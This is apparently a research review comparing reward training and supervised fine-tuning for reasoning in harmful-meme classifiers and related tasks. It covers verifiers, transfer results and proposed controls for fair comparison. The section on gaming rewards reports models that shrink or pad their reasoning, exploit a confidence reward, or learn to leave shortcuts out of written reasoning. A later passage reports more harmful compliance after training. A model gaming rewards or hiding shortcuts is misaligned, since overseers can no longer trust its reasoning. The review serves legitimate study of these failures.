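The verifier could still improve transfer for models trained on other data. In in-domain tests, it helped Qwen2.5-VL far more on Harm-C than on MuPHI, but the transfer comparison covers only models trained on MuPHI. Training an outcome-only model on Harm-C and testing it on the other datasets would show whether that gain carries over.

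CDE has a clearer effect on accuracy. When Mei and colleagues added the CDE reward to the rest of their recipe, macro-F1 on Hateful Memes rose from 78.4 to 81.1, and the score for matching human explanations rose from 5.8 to 6.2 out of 10. The gain in macro-F1 corresponds to classifying roughly 27 more of the 1,000 test memes correctly. These results are all in-domain, so they aren't evidence about transfer.

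It's also unclear how well CDE measures the quality of reasoning. Mei and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between CDE and the explanation score, so more decisive models tended to have better explanations. But each of the 60 data points is a whole system trained with three random seeds, not a single explanation. Good training could make a model both more decisive and better at explaining, even if its decisive explanations were no more likely to be sound than its hesitant ones.

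The CDE reward is meant to keep the model uncertain when it is wrong, but the results are mixed. With ordinary GRPO, the average CDE was 0.278 for right answers and 0.226 for wrong ones, so the model was less certain when it was right. The full recipe reversed this, with averages of 0.019 for right answers and 0.048 for wrong ones. But a CDE of 0.048 corresponds to more than 99 per cent certainty between two labels, so the model had also become much more certain of its mistakes. Its confidence was still more useful overall in at least one case, the 3-billion-parameter model, where the Brier score, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from 0.590 to 0.283.

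### A reward for questions that matter

The best evidence that a reasoning reward can help on new data comes from fact-checking. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to split a claim into questions, answer each from a document, and then label the claim "supported" or "refuted". They used GRPO with seven rewards, five of which depend on the questions and answers.

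One of the five, the necessity reward, tests whether each question is needed to reach the verdict. A judge model first tries to reach a verdict from the claim and all the answers, without seeing the document, and then tries again with one answer removed. For the claim that George Orwell won the Nobel Prize, for example, the answer that he never did is necessary, because without it the judge has no grounds for "refuted".

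| Judge's verdict from all answers | Verdict with one answer removed | Score for that question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | +0.5 (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

The whole answer gets the lowest score of any of its questions. To earn the full point, the judge must reach the right verdict and every question must be necessary. (Roy Dipta and colleagues say that taking the lowest score stops a harmful question from hiding behind necessary ones. By their own definitions, though, an answer can't contain both kinds, because one requires the judge's first verdict to be right and the other requires it to be wrong.)

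They first tried asking the judge how relevant each question was. The judge scored almost every question about 0.9, including questions that led to the wrong verdict. The necessity reward avoids this problem by measuring how each question affects the verdict instead of how relevant it looks.

Removing the necessity reward barely changed the average score on nine familiar benchmarks, from 86.3 to 86.2 per cent. (Scores are balanced accuracies, which give each verdict equal weight, so guessing scores 50.) On CoverBench, an unfamiliar benchmark with long documents and claims that take several steps to check, the score fell from 62.5 to 53.9. Removing the coverage reward, which checks whether the judge can reach the right verdict from all the answers, lowered the score by 5.4 points on CoverBench and 0.1 on the familiar benchmarks, so testing only on familiar data would not have shown the benefit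 of either reward.

But CoverBench scores also changed a lot for reasons that are hard to explain. In another experiment, Roy Dipta and colleagues withheld half of the correct labels during training, and the CoverBench score fell to 54.3, almost as far as it fell when they removed the necessity reward. When they withheld 90 per cent, it fell only to 60.6. They suggest that the intermediate mixtures gave the model too few consistent examples with long documents. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain these results just as well, and they trained each version only once.

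All ten alternative versions in the paper scored lower than the full system on CoverBench, but this might be because the full system had a lucky run. The untrained Qwen model scored 59.7 when prompted to think step by step, so the full training added only 2.8 points. It would be surprising, though possible, for the necessity reward, one of seven, to add 8.6 points. Repeating the runs with and without that reward would settle the question, but each run takes about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

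The paper's training data includes 1,069 claims from LLM-AggreFact, more than from any other source, even though the paper also calls this benchmark out-of-domain. The case for transfer therefore depends on CoverBench alone.

Reasoning rewards did not replace labels very well either. To score coverage on claims without a label, the system treated the majority verdict of its own eight rollouts as the right answer. With labels for only 10 per cent of the claims, it averaged 84.6 on the familiar benchmarks. The untrained model with a simple prompt scored 83.7, so training with fewer labels produced about a third of the 2.6-point gain from full training.

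If the CoverBench result holds up, the difference from CHIL may come from what the two rewards measure. CHIL's verifier checks whether an argument is internally consistent, while the necessity reward checks whether the answers lead a separate judge to the correct verdict, so a fluent but mistaken argument earns no reward. The difference may also come from the judge's size, which is eight times that of CHIL's verifier, or from the task, since checking a claim against a text may be easier to grade than interpreting a meme.

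### Does the rationale drive the verdict?

A rationale can earn a high grade without affecting the verdict. To address this, Saha and colleagues use counterfactual pairs, in which two memes differ in one part and have opposite labels. One MuPHI pair shows a person eating with chopsticks, with the caption "strange food tastes" in the harmful version and "lunch break" in the benign one. In the pairs from Hateful Memes, the words stay the same and the picture changes.

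The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the two memes different verdicts. The correct flip rate is the share in which it gets both right. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0 on both, and one that guesses at random has a flip rate of 50 per cent and a correct flip rate of 25 per cent. With prompting alone, no model tested had a correct flip rate above 35 per cent on MuPHI or 25 per cent on Hateful Memes.

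The table shows how the rates, in per cent, changed from label-only SFT to CHIL for two of the models:

| Model and pairs | Flip rate | Correct flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, MuPHI | 21.5 → 25.4 | 21.3 → 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Hateful Memes | 18.5 → 30.9 | 16.3 → 20.6 |
| InternVL3, MuPHI | 59.5 → 59.7 | 59.3 → 59.7 |
| InternVL3, Hateful Memes | 31.3 → 31.6 | 28.8 → 29.3 |

The correct flip rate rose for all three models on both datasets, by up to 5.4 points (for Qwen3-VL on Hateful Memes), though InternVL3 hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL became much more sensitive to changes in the pictures of Hateful Memes. Its flip rate rose by 12.4 points, but 8.1 of those points came from pairs in which it called the harmful meme benign and the benign one harmful.

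The MuPHI rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. After CHIL training on MuPHI, Qwen2.5-VL classified 93 of the 96 test memes correctly, but in this experiment it got both memes right in only a quarter of the pairs. Either the pairs are much harder than the test memes, or the models used here were trained differently.

The flip-rate comparison is only between CHIL and label-only SFT, so it doesn't show how much of any difference comes from the verifier and how much from the outcome reward. Flip rates also test whether the verdict depends on the meme, and a classifier that gives no rationale could pass that test.

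The direct test is still to delete or replace the rationale and see whether the verdict changes. Even if it does, the original rationale might only have justified a verdict the model already favoured, so it would help to check how certain the model was before it started writing.

Saha and colleagues did not run this test, but they used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each explanation supports the verdict that follows it. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations passed this check in 79 per cent of cases after label-only SFT, 81 per cent after outcome-only GRPO and 90 per cent after CHIL. The other two models scored three or four points higher after CHIL than after label-only SFT. In Mei and colleagues' study, human judges found the verdict consistent with the explanation in 96 per cent of cases after ordinary GRPO and 100 per cent after the full ExPO-HM recipe.

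Reward training therefore seems to make explanations and verdicts agree more often. This is expected for CHIL, because its verifier rewards that agreement. A model could also increase agreement by getting better at justifying verdicts it has already chosen.

The prompting experiments suggest that what a model writes can affect its verdict. Saha and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that made the model describe the picture and the caption separately before judging them together. On MuPHI, the second prompt raised the macro-F1 of most of the open models, some by more than 20 points. It lowered GPT-5.5's macro-F1 from 81.1 to 77.7, correcting two verdicts and making five wrong, all on harmful memes. In one of those five, the model identified the sexual meaning of the picture and caption together but then applied too narrow a definition of harm. This evidence is indirect because the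 instructions changed along with the written analysis, and it doesn't show which kind of training makes a verdict depend more on the rationale.

The necessity reward in DecomposeRL comes closer to testing whether the model relies on its reasoning, because it is based on whether the verdict changes when part of the reasoning is removed. But the verdict comes from a judge, so the reward shows that the answers are enough to convince another reader, not that the trained model relied on them. A direct test would be to remove an answer from the model's own text and let the model finish.

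### When the model games the reward

A reasoning reward can also go up without any improvement in the reasoning. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained models on ArMeme without the reward for reasoning length, the private reasoning kept getting shorter, and was sometimes empty, while the total reward rose. Without that length reward, private reasoning increased the total reward only if it led to a better label or explanation, and the model apparently needed little of it for either.

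Training amounted to a rough version of the deletion test, and the result suggests that much of the reasoning on ArMeme did not affect the verdict. This isn't conclusive, because the total reward also includes format and explanation scores, which may have risen while label accuracy stayed the same.

The length reward gives full marks to any reasoning with a length L of at least 150. Shorter reasoning gets

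exp( −(L − 150)² / 5000 )

which is 0.61 at a length of 100 and 0.01 for an empty text. Since this term has a weight of 0.10, leaving out the reasoning costs more than a quarter of what a correct label is worth. With the length reward, the reasoning stopped shrinking, and macro-F1 on ArMeme rose from 0.577 to 0.597, though accuracy slipped from 72.9 to 72.6 per cent. The reward can't tell reasoning from padding, so it may only have made the model write more.

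Mei and colleagues got longer answers without rewarding length. Their model averaged 28 tokens per answer with ordinary GRPO, barely enough for a sentence or two. When it first had to identify the type of attack and the target, and only later decide whether a meme was hateful, the average rose to 52. A harder question may lead a model to write more than a yes-or-no question does.

The CDE reward also has a loophole. An explanation that only states "this meme is hateful" makes the next word almost certain, so it gets a low CDE without giving a reason. The higher explanation scores suggest that the model didn't rely on this much, but developers using CDE should check for it.

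CHIL's verifier could reward explanations for using stock phrases. Its prompt lists words such as "together", "juxtaposition" and "therefore" as possible signs of a real connection between picture and caption. The prompt also warns against giving credit for the words alone, but a small model may not always follow that warning. A different model also gave CHIL's explanations higher grades, which is some evidence that the gains don't come only from vocabulary.

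A reward based on written reasoning could also teach a model to hide its shortcuts. If a model loses reward when its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the loss by no longer taking the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning would see the same improvement either way.

CHIL's verifier can cause this problem too, although it only adds to the reward. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a bonus for some rollouts works as a penalty for the rest. In the group of four right answers above, the two with the lowest verifier scores had negative advantages even though each had earned a bonus.

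Suppose a model trained on Harm-C has learned to answer "harmless" when uncertain, because most of the training memes are harmless. If its explanation gave this as the reason, a verifier that checks for a link between picture and caption would give it a low score. Training would then favour rollouts that reach the same verdict but justify it with such a link. The explanations would improve while the shortcut remained, and a developer could detect the shortcut only by checking the verdicts, for example on counterfactual pairs or on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless memes.

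## Is the advantage due to the reward, or to data and training budget?

When reward training beats SFT on new data, the cause may be more data or longer training rather than the reward. A reward-trained model usually learns from several answers to each input, while an SFT model learns from one, and reward training often runs for longer. CHIL's models, for example, received extra training that the label-only models in the same study did not. Researchers have debated this question for reasoning models since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems and games, and their experiments suggest how to test it fairly on a classifier.

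### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave the dispute its slogan. RL is reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules for the test.

In the card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 4 and two 2s, (10 − 4) × 2 × 2 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different solution, such as 2 × 13 − 4 ÷ 2. The prompt always included the rule in force.

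In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test required "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and one with pictures.

Chu and colleagues started every model with the same SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reward training, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

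| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The most striking result, the SFT model's fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, may be weak evidence about its sense of direction. Guessing among a handful of directions would score far more than 1.3 per cent, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions, which count as wrong however well it understands the route.

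A second set of tests avoids this problem because it changed only what the model saw. After training on black cards, the model had to play with red ones. Rewards raised its score from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent, and more SFT lowered it to 13.7. After training on routes in New York, the model had to navigate other cities, where rewards raised the score from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent and SFT lowered it to 11.1. SFT lowered scores much less here than in the navigation tests with new answer words, but rewards still worked far better. These tests are also closer to using a meme classifier on a new dataset that has the same definition of harm.

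With pictures of cards, SFT did worse than training on rewards even under the training rule, and ten more runs with different settings did not fix this. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the many reasoning tokens and learned too little from the few that name the cards. If so, this is the same dilution problem, affecting the card names instead of the verdict.

When they skipped SFT before reward training, every run on the card game failed, because the original model wrote long, rambling answers from which the scoring program could not extract a result. After too much SFT on one rule, reward training could not restore performance on the other.

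The need for SFT seems to depend on the starting model. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems in one language and tested it in ten. After training in English, GRPO averaged 62.7 per cent and SFT 45.2. After training in German, GRPO alone averaged 71.5 per cent, but SFT followed by GRPO averaged 52.6.

The card results also may not apply to classifiers. Chu and colleagues let the model try again after a checking program rejected its answer. Reward training raised the score under the changed card rule by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one. A meme classifier can't use this kind of help, because telling it that "harmful" is wrong gives away the answer.

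### Two studies of one model, with opposite results

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with rewards usually transferred better. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no previous instruction training. They trained one copy to reproduce solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. They trained another copy on the same questions, using GRPO to reward correct answers.

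The two copies scored similarly in mathematics, with 85.0 and 87.8 per cent on MATH-500. In other areas, the SFT copy often did worse than the model had before training. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, its score fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the GRPO copy scored 70.0. The SFT copy scored higher on a planning test, with 68.6 against 65.4.

Some of the SFT copy's losses seem to come from the format of its answers. It scored 2.3 per cent on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up information. Random answers would score about 50 per cent, so the SFT copy can't often have given readable answers.

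Huan and colleagues also propose a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can be misleadingly high when the gain in mathematics is very small. A third copy, trained on short solutions without extended reasoning, had barely improved at mathematics, and it scored 741.5 on other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for GRPO.

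Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, began with the same model and got the same kind of result when they stopped SFT after one epoch. Then they trained for eight. They used about 20,000 mathematics problems, with long solutions by Qwen3-32B that had passed a check for correctness. On tests outside mathematics, scores dropped sharply within the first epoch and later rose above where they had started:

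| Test | Before training | After 20 updates | After 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 37.8 | 74.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

On the science questions, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,100 when performance was lowest, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The model apparently learned to write long answers before it learned to make the extra length useful. Anyone who tested it early would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

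Repeating examples also helped. With the number and size of updates held fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on the science questions, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass over 20,000. Overtraining eventually caused broad declines in performance, but only with 16 epochs at a high learning rate that never decreased.

Ren and colleagues then compared SFT with GRPO using the same questions, number of updates, number of questions per update and limit on answer length. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, where it scored 66.0 to GRPO's 19.7. Results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues say this doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, because they did not match total computation or the number of generated tokens, and because GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward.

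Their caution is justified. Both teams trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, so it makes sense to put their runs side by side:

| Study and training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, none | 13.0 | 29.7 | 42.6 | 69.2 |
| Huan and colleagues, SFT | 52.0 | 21.9 | 55.9 | 42.3 |
| Huan and colleagues, GRPO | 55.7 | 40.6 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Ren and colleagues, none | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
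| Ren and colleagues, SFT | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Ren and colleagues, GRPO | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |

In one study, GRPO raised the model's score on the competition problems from 13.0 to 55.7, while SFT ruined its ability to follow instructions. In the other, GRPO raised the score from 14.7 to only 19.7, while SFT slightly improved instruction following. So the losing method in each paper did much worse than the same method did in the other paper. The scores aren't exactly comparable because the training questions and test procedures differ, but differences this large suggest that how well each team ran a method mattered more than which method it was.

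The better SFT run also beats the better GRPO run on three of the four tests. This comparison is unfair too, because the SFT model learned from a teacher more than twice its size, while the GRPO model learned only from its own answers and the reward for each.

### Which written solutions transfer

Ren and colleagues also varied the text that the model copied. The version most relevant to classifiers kept the same questions and answers but removed the long exploration, leaving only the final step-by-step explanation. A second version used human-written solutions of mixed quality. A third replaced mathematics with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle much like the card game, and kept the long exploration.

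| Training text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final explanation only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions, mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on long reasoning about a trivial puzzle helped more on science questions than training on tidy explanations of varied mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that what carries over is a procedure, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Most meme rationales are closer to the tidy explanations. They explain a conclusion in a few sentences and contain no false starts, so a model trained to copy them gets no examples of considering the harmless reading of a meme and rejecting it.

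Even good training text helps only if the model is capable enough to learn from it. Training on the same full reasoning greatly improved the 14-billion-parameter model on almost everything, but made the 1.7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at mathematics, programming and science. On the science questions, the smaller model learned to write answers of nearly 30,000 tokens but didn't learn to finish them well.

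Training on the long reasoning also made the larger model more likely to comply with dangerous requests. The share of test requests that got a fully harmful response rose from 20 per cent before training to 53.7 per cent after, often because the model reasoned that the request was "educational". With training on final explanations only, the figure was 23.3 per cent. This matters little for a model that only outputs verdicts, but a developer who wants one model to classify and to chat should test for it.

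### Giving SFT as many answers as rewards get

Hou and colleagues measured how much of the gap arises because SFT learns from one solution per question and GRPO from eight attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other subjects. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per question scored well below that.

They then built an SFT set with as many correct solutions to each question as the model had produced during reward training, about 39,000 in total. SFT on this set did nearly as well as reward training. Next they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers to match the total number of attempts. That made SFT about as good as reward training, perhaps because a failed solution to a mathematics problem still contains many correct steps. The best mixture of sources did slightly better than reward training. In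 a repeat with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reward training scored 42.5.

This is strong evidence that the amount of data matters. But most of the text in the best SFT set came from the reward-trained model, so a developer would have to do the reward training first. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned from rewards, but it doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary.

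Part of the original gap also comes from a single test, MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The reward-trained model scored 45.7 on it, while a model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the second model was almost certainly failing to state its choice in the expected form. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' 12-task averages.

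### Training on the model's own correct answers

An SFT set can come from the model itself instead of a teacher. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers each question many times, a program discards the wrong answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The model writes this text in its own words, without seeing the correct answers. The remaining differences from GRPO are that this method doesn't penalize wrong answers or draw new samples as the model improves. Comparing the two is therefore the cleanest way to find out what the reward adds.

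*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task. One such problem would be to take the whole numbers from 10 to 60, keep the multiples of 3, add up the digits of each, and give the largest sum, which is 12. SFT and GRPO used the same questions and the same checking program. To make sure bad settings weren't holding SFT back, Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of settings for it, but only one recipe for GRPO. Chaudhry also wrote down predictions for the main comparisons before training.

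| Training questions | SFT on own correct answers | GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Those the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Before training, the model scored 67.3, so SFT on its own answers had barely changed the score. A third version repeated the procedure for three rounds, drawing new answers from the latest model each time. It reached 70.1, closing about 30 per cent of the largest gap. Chaudhry could not draw conclusions about harder, unfamiliar problems, because a quarter to a half of GRPO's answers to them ran past the length limit and scored zero.

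The SFT result was probably weak because the model was trained on its own correct answers, most of which came from questions it could already answer easily. Hard questions made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, whereas GRPO's gains came mainly from hard questions. Keeping the same number of answers for each question might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test that.

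Studies of other versions of filtered fine-tuning have reached different conclusions. Chaudhry cites two in which it performed about as well as GRPO when it drew new samples from the current model at every iteration. Chaudhry also cites a study closer to classification, in which Aojun Lu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on correct image labels. SFT beat GRPO on new data once they had filtered the training examples by difficulty. How examples are selected may therefore explain part of the advantage of rewards, although a similar selection did not help in the counting task.

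The only evidence on memes is a suggestive finding by Mei and colleagues that, on familiar datasets, label training beat SFT on a model's own correct attempts.

### The nearest experiment to a classifier

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) uses training data much more like a classifier's. The paper is about abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation. Its training tasks include choosing the more likely of two causes, judging whether a premise would explain an event, and deciding whether evidence supports a claim about the climate. In other tasks, the model must produce a missing fact or a short program.

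One copy of each model was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for the right answer. Another was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,920 rationales, one for each training example, most of them three to five sentences long. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote the rationales after seeing the correct answers. SFT ran for five epochs, and a validation set was used to choose which checkpoint to keep. Both copies were tested on 11 tasks that neither had trained on.

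GRPO beat SFT on all 11 tasks with Qwen3-4B and on nine with a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. On average, GRPO improved Qwen3-4B by 5.9 points and the DeepSeek model by 3.8 over their untrained versions, while SFT lowered both by 0.4.

One task, a set of murder mysteries, has a large effect on these averages. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score on it by 30 points. Without that task, GRPO's average lead over SFT falls from 4.2 points to 1.9 for DeepSeek, but only from 6.3 to 5.1 for Qwen. Some of the lead may also come from more readable answers, as in the mathematics studies. On StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no, the untrained Qwen model scored 38 per cent, the SFT copy 37 and the GRPO copy 43. All three scores are worse than guessing would achieve, so GRPO may partly have taught the model to finish its answers properly.

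The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of hindsight and quantity. The copy trained with SFT saw one rationale per example, written by another model that knew the answer, while GRPO sampled four attempts each time it used an example. Ren et al. and Hou et al. got strong SFT results from solutions whose writers had to find the answer themselves. Nobody has trained Salimi et al.'s models on rationales of that kind.

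Training with rewards did not guarantee transfer either. When Salimi and colleagues ran the same kind of GRPO on general reasoning problems instead of abduction problems, the two models ended 0.8 and 1.7 points below their starting scores. For Qwen, changing the training problems therefore made slightly more difference than switching from SFT to rewards.

### A fair test for a classifier

These experiments suggest several controls that would make it much easier to interpret a comparison of rationale SFT and reward training on memes or similar tasks.

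1. **Same inputs.** Both methods should train on the same memes with the same labels, and both models should write a rationale before the verdict in the test. A third model trained only on labels shows whether either kind of reasoning was worth the trouble.
2. **Same number of correct rationales.** Suppose there are 1,000 training memes and GRPO samples eight answers to each, of which 80 per cent are right. In one pass, it has 6,400 rationales with correct verdicts to learn from. An SFT model with one reference per meme has 1,000. It should get several different rationales for each meme, matched meme by meme as Hou and colleagues did. Adding the wrong answers as well makes less sense here than in mathematics, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends in exactly the wrong label.
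3. **Same compute.** No single number captures this. On Chaudhry's easy questions, both methods had 19,200 sampled answers, but SFT then trained on 47.2 million tokens in 6,920 updates and GRPO on 12.4 million in 300. A study should report the cost of generating text as well as the cost of training on it, and should put equal effort into tuning each method.
4. **Several checkpoints.** Testing each model on new datasets at several points in training would reveal a dip before a recovery, or a peak before a decline. The choice of a final checkpoint should rest on a dataset that is neither the training set nor one of the final tests, since accuracy on familiar memes may keep rising after transfer has started to fall.
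5. **The model's own filtered rationales.** One SFT model should learn from its own answers that reached the right verdict, with a limit per meme so that easy ones don't dominate. With two labels, that filter lets in lucky guesses, so it is worth adding a second version in which a grader also rejects bad arguments.
6. **A count of unreadable answers.** A model that forgets to state its verdict has a different problem from one that misjudges the meme, and a single accuracy score hides the difference.

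The results would then help identify the cause. If SFT on the model's own rationales transferred as well as GRPO, the benefit would come from the text and not from penalising mistakes. If it transferred badly but SFT on several teacher-written rationales per meme did well, the model's own rationales would have lacked useful ideas. If GRPO still transferred better in all these comparisons, that would be good evidence that the reward itself helps. Each version also needs several random seeds, because the differences in transfer reported for memes are often no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

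### From long mathematics to short verdicts

The advice to train for longer may apply least well here. Ren and colleagues link the early dip to the difficulty of learning solutions that run to thousands of tokens, while a meme rationale has about 150. Results from their smallest model give some support for this: its MATH-500 score fell from 58.9 to 42.9 early in training on full reasoning, but only to 55.2 with final explanations. A classifier trained on short rationales might have no dip to recover from, and more epochs would then mainly help it to memorise. This is easy to check, and neither outcome should be assumed.

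Filtering by correctness also helps less in classification than in mathematics, because more lucky guesses pass the filter. GRPO has the same weakness, so this doesn't obviously favour either method, but neither can be expected to do as well as it does in mathematics.

The kind of new data also differs between the studies. Going from mathematics to programming changes the subject, and much of what the studies measured was whether a model kept its general abilities. A meme classifier does the same job on a new dataset, with different pictures and perhaps a different definition of harm. The tests with red cards and unfamiliar cities are better analogies for the change in pictures. The test that changed the value of a king is a better analogy for the change in definition, provided that the prompt states the new definition. If the definition changes and the prompt doesn't say so, as when a classifier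 trained on Hateful Memes is tested on MuPHI, we can't expect the model to work out the new definition, whichever way it was trained.

The same confounders should apply to classification. Too few rationales, a checkpoint chosen too early and answers in the wrong form can make SFT look bad on any task, and poor tuning can do the same to GRPO. Salimi and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on the direction of the effect, because they used short rationales and many of their tasks have fixed labels. Their results favour rewards, but the comparison was with SFT on a single rationale per example, from a writer who already knew the answer.
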